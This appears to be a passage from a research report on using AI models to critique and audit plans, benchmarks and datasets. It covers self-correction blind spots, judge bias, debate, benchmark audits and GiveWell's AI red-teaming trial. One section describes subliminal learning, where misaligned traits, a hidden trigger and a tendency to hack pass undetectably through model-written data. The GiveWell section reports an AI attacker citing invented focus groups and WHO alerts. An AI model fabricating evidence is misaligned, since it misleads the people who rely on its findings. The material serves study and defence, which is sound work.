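A same-model attacker may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it doesn't use that knowledge on its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message clearly has the knowledge to recognize it.

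Tsui measured the gap as a *blind spot*:

Blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error ÷ success rate after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28 ÷ 80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 freely available models that answer without long reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

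The cause appears to be the usual training examples, which show polished answers and almost never a writer stopping to fix a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced it by 76% in one model. Models trained to reason at length had almost no blind spot. Qwen3-32B, which can answer directly or reason at length, recovered from 4.5% of the errors when answering directly, 79% after "Wait" was added and 89% when reasoning.

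This supports moving the attack to a fresh session, where the model receives the text as someone else's. The benefit is likely to be small for current models, most of which reason before they answer. Tsui's models also had no instruction to check their work, whereas an attacker always has one, and that instruction may have much the same effect as "Wait". In Song's experiment, the fresh Claude session scored only 1.5 F1 points higher than the same-session review, and the difference was not significant.

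When someone else proposes corrections, a model may also be about as likely to accept them for its own draft as for another model's. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) gave mid-range models corrections to their own drafts that a program had confirmed were improvements. The models accepted these about 5 percentage points less often than a model that had not written the draft, a difference well within chance. So once a checker has confirmed a finding, the model that wrote the draft will probably act on it in tasks where a rule determines what counts as better.

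### Preference for its own text

Even with no blind spot, a same-model attacker could criticise a plan too lightly because it favours the plan's writing style. Early studies found that models rate their own answers above those of other models, but much of that effect came from how researchers measured it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with an extra control. When a model can't tell which of two answers is better, its guesses can look like favouritism. The control estimated the effect of this uncertainty from comparisons that didn't include the model's own answer. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

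The remaining bias varies by model and task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that graded medical answers against lists of criteria. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of related models. The bias was comparatively low for criteria that a grader could verify, which is another reason to ask an attacker for faults backed by evidence instead of a general opinion of the plan.

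A preference for model-written text that all models share may be a bigger problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 chose between a person's description of a product and a model's description of the same product. All five chose GPT-4's description 77–95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. Across products, research abstracts and films, each model favoured its own text over other models' text by only about 2 percentage points, which was not significant. Using another company's model as the attacker would not have removed the shared preference. An AI-written plan that sounds convincing to one model will probably sound convincing to the others.

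Telling the attacker who wrote the plan introduces a bias of its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that writing style couldn't affect the ratings, and then all the models rated the selections. Without labels, the models' preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With labels, all ten models gave higher scores to a selection described as their own than to one described as another model's, whether or not the description was true. The average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

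An office could use this by telling a same-model attacker that another model wrote the plan. But Chae and colleagues measured scores, and a harsher score doesn't necessarily reflect a real fault, so leaving the author's name out is safer.

### Opposing roles for copies of one model

Another way to get more out of one model is to give its copies opposing roles. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, a system that does this to check research claims. An Advocate looks for supporting evidence in published papers, a Skeptic looks for caveats and contrary results, and an Arbitrator decides whether each claim is supported, contested, refuted or unknown. All three run on DeepSeek-R1-32B. The Advocate and the Skeptic work separately, so neither can simply agree with the other.

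Eze used 40 research hypotheses to compare VerifyAgent, which assigns opposing roles, with a debate between copies that had identical instructions. Eze measured disagreement by converting each side's claims into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating how similar they were, with 1 meaning the same. Similarity fell from 0.918 with identical instructions to 0.852 with opposing roles, and the share of claims that ended up contested rose from 15.4% to 22.0%.

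These results are weaker evidence of real disagreement than they seem. Whenever similarity exceeded 0.85, VerifyAgent ran the two roles again with instructions not to overlap, so this rule partly caused the lower similarity. A single copy criticizing its own work marked 20.1% of claims as contested, nearly as many as the three roles did. The test also had no answer key, so nobody knows whether the additional claims were correctly marked as contested. Eze describes mixed panels, such as one whose Skeptic runs on a different model, as an important untested alternative.

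A small security audit by Song compared the effects of changing a model's perspective and changing the model itself. Three models searched two software libraries for weaknesses, each from the perspective of an attacker, a defender and a system architect. The lists of findings overlapped by an average of 23% when the same model changed perspective, and 15% when different models took the same perspective. Changing the perspective redirected a model's search, and changing the model redirected it somewhat further. But Song did not check whether the findings were real, and lists of false alarms would also overlap very little.

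More theatrical roles can reduce accuracy. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave small models eccentric characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and average accuracy in debates fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Trios with nearly identical characters did worst, so the characters caused the loss and the variety among them recovered a little of it. Looking for contrary evidence demands much less of a model than playing a character, and larger models may do both better.

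### Debate against simple voting

In a debate, the copies also read one another's answers and revise their own. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, tested whether this helps when all participants are the same model. Four copies of a small, a medium or a very large model answered 50 multiple-choice questions, many of them about common misconceptions, then criticized one another and revised their answers over four rounds. None of the groups improved, and the small and medium models' groups got slightly worse.

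A group of four different models did improve. The improvement disappeared when Pecher replaced the criticism with irrelevant text or had each model revise its answers alone, so the content of the criticism seems to have mattered. But the models ranged from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, and the weaker ones may simply have adopted the stronger ones' answers. In a sample of ten questions, the largest model got one or two fewer right during the debate than when it revised alone, while the others mostly did better. A group of four different but very small models got worse, so diversity alone does not appear to be enough. Song's experiment has the same problem of interpretation.

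Debate also takes a lot of computation because it generates many answers, so a fair test has to give the alternative the same number of answers. Ferreira and colleagues ran such a test on 23 small models. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model. On four sets of questions, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time on average, the debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The debate used 3.4 times as much text as the vote because each copy had to keep rereading the others' answers. Nearly all of the debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

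In the same comparison with 80 teams of three different models, answering separately and voting won again, by about one percentage point. Members of the mixed teams did seem to really disagree, since these teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of copies of one model overturned 43%.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting usually matched debate on seven sets of questions. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate was slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. *MADIAVE* (2025) is more favourable to debate. Its models had to infer product details that a listing did not state. With ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%.

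All of these studies measured whether a group settled on the right answer, which attackers do not need to do. Their results still imply that, for the same budget, several separate attacks are probably more useful than several rounds of argument among copies of a model.

### Planted errors and natural ones

All the experiments with planted errors probably understate shared errors, the ones that both author and reviewer miss, which matter most when the same model does both jobs. When Claude planted a factual error in its own tutorial, it had to know that the statement was false, so a fresh Claude session had a good chance of recognizing it. When Claude made an error while writing the tutorial, it believed the statement was right, or at least didn't notice that it was wrong. In the hospital's plan, the author's model could easily spot a planted change from "5 days" to "7 days", but it may not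 detect a natural error in code it wrote, such as deleting the patients who are still in hospital.

Tsui's results were very different for natural errors, which the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, and a fresh session cannot supply that knowledge.

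*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that answered questions about medical images and then checked their answers. The models tended to accept their own wrong answers, and they favored their own answers more strongly, on average, when those answers were wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models no longer make shallow errors, so the errors they do make are "deeper" and harder for them to correct. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why reasoning models gain so little from checking their own work. It would also mean that planted errors become a worse substitute for natural ones as models improve.

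If so, the 14-point gain from adding GPT-5.4 could be too low, because the author's model has an advantage with planted errors that it would not have with its own mistakes. Song looked for this in an older collection of natural errors, made up of 649 faulty answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. One review by the answering model and one by Claude 3 Opus together detected 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the answering model, which is not a clear difference. In that check, models from early 2024 judged only whether an answer contained an error, not what the error was. The result does not support the idea that an outside model helps more with natural errors, but the check is too different from the main experiment to rule it out.

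Planted errors can also be too easy to find because they don't fit the surrounding text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into research papers and asked people to rate 50 of these contradictions. The raters said 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them. An attacker could notice such a passage because it reads oddly, without understanding what is wrong with it. Natural errors usually fit better because the author wrote them together with the surrounding text.

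## Audits of real datasets

Datasets already in use contain errors that their makers overlooked, so auditing one is a more realistic test than searching for planted errors. With no planted errors to count, researchers ask experts to confirm the attacker's findings or compare them with faults that experts found separately. Several of these audits examine *benchmarks*, the sets of tasks and answers for measuring AI models.

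### Contradictions between the parts of a test

A benchmark for AI agents can go wrong in more ways than a list of questions and answers because each task has four parts: an instruction, a reference solution (a program the makers believe is correct), a script that scores the agent's output, and an environment (the software and files the agent works with). *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes BenchGuard, a system that gives a language model all four parts and has it look for contradictions between them.

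In one task, the instruction named one data file, but the reference solution read a different one. In another, agents had to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script searched for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. The researchers blame such contradictions on *solution fixation*, in which people who have written a solution find its choices so obvious that they forget to put them in the instruction.

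The model handles each task in a single request. It works out what the task requires, then checks the reference solution, the scoring script, the instruction and the environment in turn. Before reporting, it merges findings that one fix would resolve and splits those that need separate fixes. For each finding, it gives evidence, a severity rating and an estimate of the probability that the defect is real. BenchGuard drops findings with an estimated probability below 0.3.

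The researchers ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its makers and nine subject experts had reviewed over several rounds. BenchGuard found 12 defects that the makers then confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12, and the other four models identified 7 each. These figures do not reliably measure recall, because the list of 12 came from the audit and leaves out any defect that every model missed.

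The ScienceAgentBench team later released a repaired version, which raised some scores and lowered others. One small model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2% because the repaired tasks accepted valid solutions that the old ones had rejected. On a different measure, a specially trained version of that model fell from 43.1% to 41.2% because the old tests had overstated its performance.

### What five models found together

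BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a fairer test of recall. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and BenchGuard divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five models then audited the same 50 tasks.

| Attacker | Expert-identified issues matched (of 24) | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
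| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

Together the five models found 20 of the 24 issues, seven more than the best model found alone. If the models had missed issues independently, all five would have missed only about one issue, instead of four. One of those four was an ambiguous "frequency ratio". An AI judge decided which findings matched which issues. The researchers checked its exact matches by hand and found no mistakes, but two other AI judges would have counted 19 and 17 issues as found.

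The researchers did not run Opus 4.6 five times, so the gain from 13 to 20 could partly come from more attempts. Repeated runs would probably have helped somewhat, as they did in Song's experiment.

A majority vote would have found fewer issues than Opus 4.6 did alone, because only 11 of the 24 issues were matched by three or more models. The models were also good at finding different kinds of issues. For example, only GPT-5.4 reported that an AI judge in the scoring system too strongly favored one way of solving a task.

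Of the 383 findings, 111 fully or partly matched an expert's revision and 272 did not. Many findings are duplicates, because several models often reported the same thing. The researchers call such a match *alignment*. The share of aligned findings would equal precision only if the experts had found every fault, and they had not. In one task, for example, the reference program removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the instruction doesn't mention this. An agent that used all the data could therefore get a different answer. All five models reported this problem and the experts did not, so all five findings count as unaligned.

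The experts' revisions can also be unnecessary. In one case the experts told agents to report a decimal instead of a percentage, although the scoring system already accepted both. An attacker that sensibly ignored the format would lose credit.

To see what the unaligned findings were worth, the researchers sorted all 272 by hand:

- 112 were complaints about scoring that demonstrated no harm.
- 48 disputed defensible scientific choices.
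- 44 asked for information that the environment already supplied.
- 44 were valid but unimportant clarifications.
- 24 described strong contradictions that could change an answer.

The findings in the last group covered five separate faults, including the missing samples and a scoring script that deletes minus signs. The researchers checked all five but describe them only as possible defects. If all 24 findings in this group are real, along with every full or partial match, precision is 135 out of 383, or about 35%. Sorting the findings took less than an hour, so even at this precision the audit required little human time, and it was also cheap.

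### Five copies of one model

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* checked whether the answers in MedCalc-Bench were right, whereas BenchGuard mostly checked whether a test's parts agreed with one another. MedCalc-Bench asks models to read a patient's notes and compute a medical score, such as stroke risk. GPT-4 had helped write the answer key by extracting the relevant values from the notes, and scripts did the arithmetic. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. Another question called for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

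The attacker was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model from a different developer. In the first round, five copies examined each of the 1,047 test answers, with access to the original working and a web search. The researchers marked 279 answers (26.6%) as likely errors because at least four of the five copies objected to them. A physician reviewed seven of these answers and agreed with the objection every time.

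In the second round, five new copies received only the notes and the question, so the original answer could not influence them. They could also run code and declare a question unanswerable. The researchers accepted a new answer when at least four copies agreed, or when three agreed and another came very close. This produced 887 new answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were verdicts that the question was unanswerable. Together they make up 27.3% of the test set. The first round's figure was similar, at 26.6%, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the same model could have made the same mistakes in both rounds.

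Physicians then recomputed 50 of the answers on which the old and new keys disagreed most. Their answers matched the new key in 37 cases (74%) and the old key in 10. The 74% is not an estimate of the new key's overall accuracy, because the cases were chosen for being contentious and only one physician recomputed each.

Voting among copies works well against random errors. If each copy has an independent 20% chance of misreading a number, the chance that at least four of the five misread it is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7%. Voting also shows where the model is inconsistent. The copies failed to agree on 160 answers, which the researchers set aside instead of guessing.

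But the researchers acknowledge that the vote cannot remove errors the copies share, such as a misunderstood scoring rule. The physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 new answers, even though all 50 had passed the vote. When the researchers found that Gemini had consistently misapplied a rule, they corrected its other answers that used it. One physician's check could therefore fix many shared errors, which a sixth copy of Gemini probably could not have done.

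The wrong answers affected people who used the benchmark. Leading models scored 16–23 percentage points higher on the corrected key than on the original. Some of that increase could come from models making the same mistakes as Gemini, which produced most of the corrected key. A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's. On the 50 cases that physicians had answered, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% late in training, and the copy trained on Gemini's averaged 51.9%.

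### Calculation against reading

A calculation can catch errors that every copy of a model accepts. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested this on mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the translated statement, but not that the translation matches what the mathematician meant.

Mei and Douglas combined three checks. In the first, GPT-5.5 compares the original with the Lean translation, and with another model's translation of the Lean back into English. The second substitutes numbers into the Lean statement and calculates whether it holds. The third, a *vacuity check*, looks for theorems that are true only because they are empty.

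The numerical check flagged 76 statements in Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level statements. Of these, 35 already had "incorrect" labels and 41 had "correct" labels. Experts found real defects in all 41. The reading check flagged 50 statements with "correct" labels, and 25 of those were false alarms.

One of the 41 concerned a function *f* with *f*(0) ≠ 0 that is smooth on and around the unit disc. The statement compared the number 1 with the first terms of the function's power series, divided by *f*(0). It claimed that the difference is never more than *C*|*z*|^(*m*+1), where *m* is the highest power in the series and *C* is a constant. For the function *e^z* with *m* = 1, the claim becomes:

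|1 − (1 + *z*)| = |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|²

At *z* = 0.1, *C* must be at least 10, and at *z* = 0.001 it must be at least 1,000. No constant works for every *z*, so the statement is false. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both correctly accepted the Lean version as a faithful translation of the original, which contained the same mistake. An attacker that only compares a report with its source will likewise miss any error that appears in both.

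The vacuity check found a different kind of fault, a theorem whose assumptions contradicted one another. The check replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict one another. The original theorem described infinitely many zeros of a function, listed in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list in order of real part. No such list exists because some zeros have positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none comes first. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepted the proof. None of the other methods that Mei and Douglas tested caught this fault.

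A numerical check catches far fewer defects than a reading check. It cannot handle many definitions, limits and infinite sums, and it can miss a statement that fails only at a few points. Among 617 research-level statements, the numerical check flagged 12, of which 8 had real defects. The reading check flagged 367 and found about 205 defects. Even so, an office should not let a model's approval overrule a failed calculation.

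### Traits that reading cannot find

Data written by a model can also carry traits that neither reading nor a numerical check is likely to reveal. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to it. The current version of the paper appeared in Nature as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

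In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which made it broadly *misaligned*, meaning it gave harmful or antisocial answers to ordinary questions. Its students learned from number sequences that contained none of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When students learned instead from reasoning about school mathematics,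 filtered to keep only correct and harmless-looking examples, the rate was about 8%.

Cloud and colleagues tried three ways of finding the traits by reading the data. People inspected the most common outputs, one model judged whether examples referred to the trait, and another model read many examples in its prompt. None of these methods reliably found the traits, and the model that read the examples in its prompt did not acquire them.

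The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they started from the same weights, but other mismatched pairs did not reliably do so.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain why. In a simple case, teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output on some input shifts by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to imitate that output, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is:

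Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and almost always moves towards it, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found evidence that the signal has no meaning for a reader to discover. Adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened the effect if the trait were carried by meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. The trait seems to travel through accidental connections that the two models share.

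How often this happens in practice is uncertain. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time without it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to the setup, but still transferred a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour and a tendency to hack.

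Using a different base model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found weaker transfer between different models. However, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) cite work in which traits transferred between models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

A model-written dataset may therefore be unsafe to train on even if an attacker reads it and finds nothing wrong. Using a different model as the attacker does not solve this, because the text may contain nothing that any reader could recognize. Whoever plans to train on the data should find out which model wrote it and whether that model shares a base with the one they are training. They should also test the trained model's behaviour with the system prompts it will have in real use. This is much less of a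 concern for a hospital that only reads a model-written spreadsheet, since reading the data did not transfer the traits.

Some newer methods can find hidden traits, but they work by optimization or training. SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given dataset. It first adjusts a string of numbers that stands in for the instruction, then has the model put those numbers into words. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting instruction named the teacher's favourite animal. When GPT-5.4-mini proposed instructions after seeing examples from the data and scores for its earlier attempts, it succeeded in none of 20 runs.

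Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, looked for the trait in changes to the student's weights. They trained the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The skills it learned varied between datasets, but the trait changed the weights in nearly the same way each time, so the most consistent change pointed to it. Amplifying that change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. The method always finds some consistent change, even if it isn't a trait, so a person has to interpret the result. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also identifies traits from weight changes, without access to the training data.

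It can help to audit a dataset with the same model that generated it. In its main tests, SALVE ran on the model that had written the numbers, so it could use the accidental connections that carried the trait. A model may be a poor judge of its own reasoning and still be the best tool for detecting what it has left in its data.

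## A charity evaluator's trial on its own assumptions

The estimates behind real spending decisions usually have no right answer that an auditor can work out, unlike most benchmark tasks, such as calculating a patient's stroke-risk score. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to programmes, mostly in health, based on how much good each dollar seems to do. Its estimates depend on assumptions about things like how long the insecticide on a bed net lasts and how many children finish a course of malaria drugs.

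Between May and September 2025, GiveWell's staff used AI systems to red-team its research in six areas: chlorinating drinking water, treating acute malnutrition in children, screening pregnant women for syphilis, malaria vaccines, insecticide-treated bed nets, and seasonal malaria drugs, which children take during the months when infection is most common. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the trial.

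### How the trial worked

GiveWell's researchers spend more than 70,000 hours a year reviewing evidence but do not have time to red-team every programme. They first gave a model a published report and asked for critiques. Its critiques repeated concerns already covered in the report, included academic points that made no difference to the estimate, and exaggerated speculative problems.

After some trial and error, GiveWell settled on three steps:

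1. ChatGPT 5 Pro, using its Deep Research feature, summarized the academic literature on the programme in 15–20 pages.
2. The attacker received this summary, GiveWell's report and internal documents such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts. The prompt told it to write 20–30 objections without filtering them, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate the effect on cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15.
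3. Researchers spent about an hour reading the findings and choosing which to investigate.

The prompt listed six kinds of problem to consider, including weak evidence, practical difficulties and results that might not hold in other places. To draw out less obvious objections, it also included questions such as "What existing local solutions might this disrupt?" The attacker had to give its confidence in each finding and explain why it was new. GiveWell did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so it does not know which ones helped.

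The staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro for red-teaming, and felt that ChatGPT gave the most consistently useful findings. People had done the original research, so no model was red-teaming its own work. But ChatGPT relied on a literature summary that it had also written, so it could easily miss any important study the summary left out. For syphilis, the summary included studies that GiveWell had not seen, but GiveWell's own later review found others that the summary had missed.

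### What the staff kept

| Area | Findings | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | three runs, no total given | 3 | 0 |

In the five areas with totals, staff kept 14 of about 85 findings, or 16%, which is close to GiveWell's overall estimate that about 15% were useful. Most of the others were unlikely to affect the conclusions or rested on misunderstandings of the research. Some were criticisms of data sources that GiveWell does not use.

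One new finding concerned *turbidity*, or cloudiness, in water. Floods wash soil into the water supply, and chlorine disinfects cloudy water less well. The attacker added that none of the trials measuring chlorination's effect on deaths ran during a severe flood year. GiveWell has not checked that claim, but it wants to find out whether programmes adjust the chlorine dose when the water is cloudy.

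Another was about *regression to the mean*, where an unusually low measurement tends to be followed by a more typical one. GiveWell estimated the benefit of malnutrition treatment partly by comparing children's weight at admission and discharge. Suppose a child's readings average 8 kg but vary from 7.8 to 8.2 kg depending on how much the child has drunk. If the programme admits the child on a 7.8 kg day, the next reading will be 0.2 kg higher on average, even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate. Benefits that the estimate leaves out, such as antibiotics and referrals to a doctor, may partly offset the error.

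For syphilis, the attacker pointed out that a test can produce many false positives where the disease is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pregnant women have syphilis, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Even if it detects all 10 infections, it also flags about 50 uninfected women, so about five in six positive results are false. GiveWell had not modelled how the share of false positives would vary between places.

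Staff had already thought of the other 11 useful findings, but the documents they gave the attacker did not mention them. One was that sea containers carrying bed nets can get hotter than 50°C, which might weaken the insecticide before anyone hangs the nets up. GiveWell sees these findings as evidence that the attacker can identify real problems. A reader of its post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the model might have learned them in training from something GiveWell had published. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell replied that the findings were not in the source documents or in GiveWell's public writing on those topics.

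Phillips said the attacker mainly helped by searching the literature and comparing it with GiveWell's reports, rather than by original thought. He thought it works best when there is plenty of research that GiveWell has not yet read, as with syphilis. It works less well for bed nets, which GiveWell has studied thoroughly, and for malaria vaccines, which have a smaller literature. This is plausible, but the counts only weakly support it. Staff kept three findings each for syphilis and bed nets, and syphilis had only one more new finding than bed nets.

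### Invented evidence for real problems

One of the attacker's critiques was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. It cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, but the model could not substantiate them when the staff asked for details, and a quick search found no such groups. GiveWell still considers the concern plausible and plans to ask officials about it. The attacker's output also cited World Health Organization alerts about the penicillin that treats syphilis, and GiveWell believes those alerts are fabricated too. Even so, the staff decided that they had spent too little time investigating substandard drugs.

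A checker that rejected every finding with a false citation would therefore have discarded useful ones. A better checker would delete the citation, look for real evidence, and then judge the concern. Phillips reports that asking for many citations at the start made the findings worse, presumably because the prompt contained too many instructions. The researchers had more success asking for sources later in the same chat, once a finding seemed credible. Phillips thinks newer models may handle both requests at once.

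The attacker's numbers were also unreliable. It would write that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" with no sound basis. The AI tools GiveWell's staff tried couldn't handle its most complex spreadsheets, which have more than 1,500 rows and ten tabs. So the attacker could name a doubtful assumption but not calculate how wrong it would have to be to change a grant.

### What a useful finding cost

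Each report took about 75 minutes of human time, 15 to set up the attack and 60 to review the results. If 15% of 15 findings are useful, a report produces 2.25 useful findings on average, and each takes about 33 minutes of human time. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%. That would reduce the time per useful finding to about 17 minutes, but GiveWell had not systematically repeated the test.

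New findings took more time. At that rate, the six areas took about seven and a half hours and produced six findings that GiveWell had not considered, or one every 75 minutes. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the staff reviewed three sets of findings on seasonal malaria drugs. These figures also leave out the time spent investigating a finding once someone decides it is worth pursuing.

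Whether this is a good use of time depends on what researchers would otherwise do. Phillips acknowledged that GiveWell had not rigorously compared the attacks with having researchers read the literature themselves. He felt the attacks were worthwhile for syphilis and family planning but not for bed nets or vaccinations. A fair comparison would give another researcher 75 minutes to look for faults, then have colleagues judge both lists without knowing how each was produced.

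GiveWell did not expect the AI attacks to cause major changes in its grants, but its earlier red-teaming by people had done so. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* describes a 2023 review of GiveWell's four top charities. The review identified 14 issues, four of which GiveWell classed as mistakes. GiveWell roughly estimates that addressing the issues led to about $37 million in grants that it would not otherwise have made in 2024 and prevented about $20 million in others, out of a total of $340 million.

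The comparison is uneven because the human review concentrated on GiveWell's largest programmes. But that review's most valuable finding came from simply comparing several sources for how many people a disease kills. GiveWell had relied on only one, and the comparison showed that it had greatly underestimated malaria deaths in Chad. It then directed more than $29 million in new funding there. An AI attacker could have made the same comparison if it had been given the figures and told to look for large differences. In its 2025 prompt, GiveWell asked for objections that went beyond the documents, which may have encouraged speculation at the expense of this kind of routine check.

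### What the trial could and could not measure

GiveWell's trial had no planted errors, so it cannot measure recall. The 15% is not strictly a measure of precision either, because a finding that staff considered "worth investigating" might turn out to be mistaken.

The trial does provide evidence that planted errors cannot. A researcher who plants an error by changing a 5 to a 7 already knows that it is a fault and that it is new. At GiveWell, most of the human work went into deciding whether each finding was a fault, whether anyone already knew about it and whether it could affect a grant. A planted-error experiment would have given the attacker full credit for detecting a trivial mistake and probably none for asking about floods.

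The results also depend on who judged the findings. The teams responsible for the grants did much of the reviewing, so they were partly judging criticism of their own work. They knew the work well enough to spot objections to data they did not use, but they may also have been too quick to reject objections to their own choices. If so, the true share of useful findings would be higher than 15%. Outside experts could have reviewed a sample of the rejected findings to see how often this happened.

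GiveWell came close to measuring the AI's recall, meaning the share of known problems it found, for seasonal malaria drugs. While the AI red-teaming was under way, a human team spent several weeks red-teaming the programme's monitoring, delivery and costs. GiveWell reports that the AI raised some of the same concerns about monitoring, but does not say how many it missed. If the human team had found 20 problems and the AI had matched 8, its recall would have been 40%. A repeat of this test would need to happen before the human findings are public, since a newer model might otherwise have had access to them.

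One of the matching concerns was whether children take all their doses. A health worker oversees the first day's dose, but parents or other carers give the next two at home, and GiveWell relies partly on their reports. The attacker suggested testing dried blood samples. By August 2026, GiveWell was paying for such tests in Burkina Faso. The suggestion was evidently sensible, but this can't be credited to the attacker because the staff had already identified the problem.

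### A rival pipeline

GiveWell invited other people to try their own methods on its reports. An AI architect who posts on the forum as Tsondo responded with a six-stage system built on Claude, which *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (Tsondo, 2026) describes. Tsondo argued that GiveWell's poor results came from putting all the material into one prompt and asking one model to do everything. The new system gives each job to a separate agent:

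1. A Decomposer divides the research into narrow questions.
2. An Investigator for each question proposes faults, without citing evidence. Its instructions list the data GiveWell uses, the adjustments GiveWell has already made and the matters that it should not re-examine.
3. A Verifier looks for real evidence and checks every factual claim.
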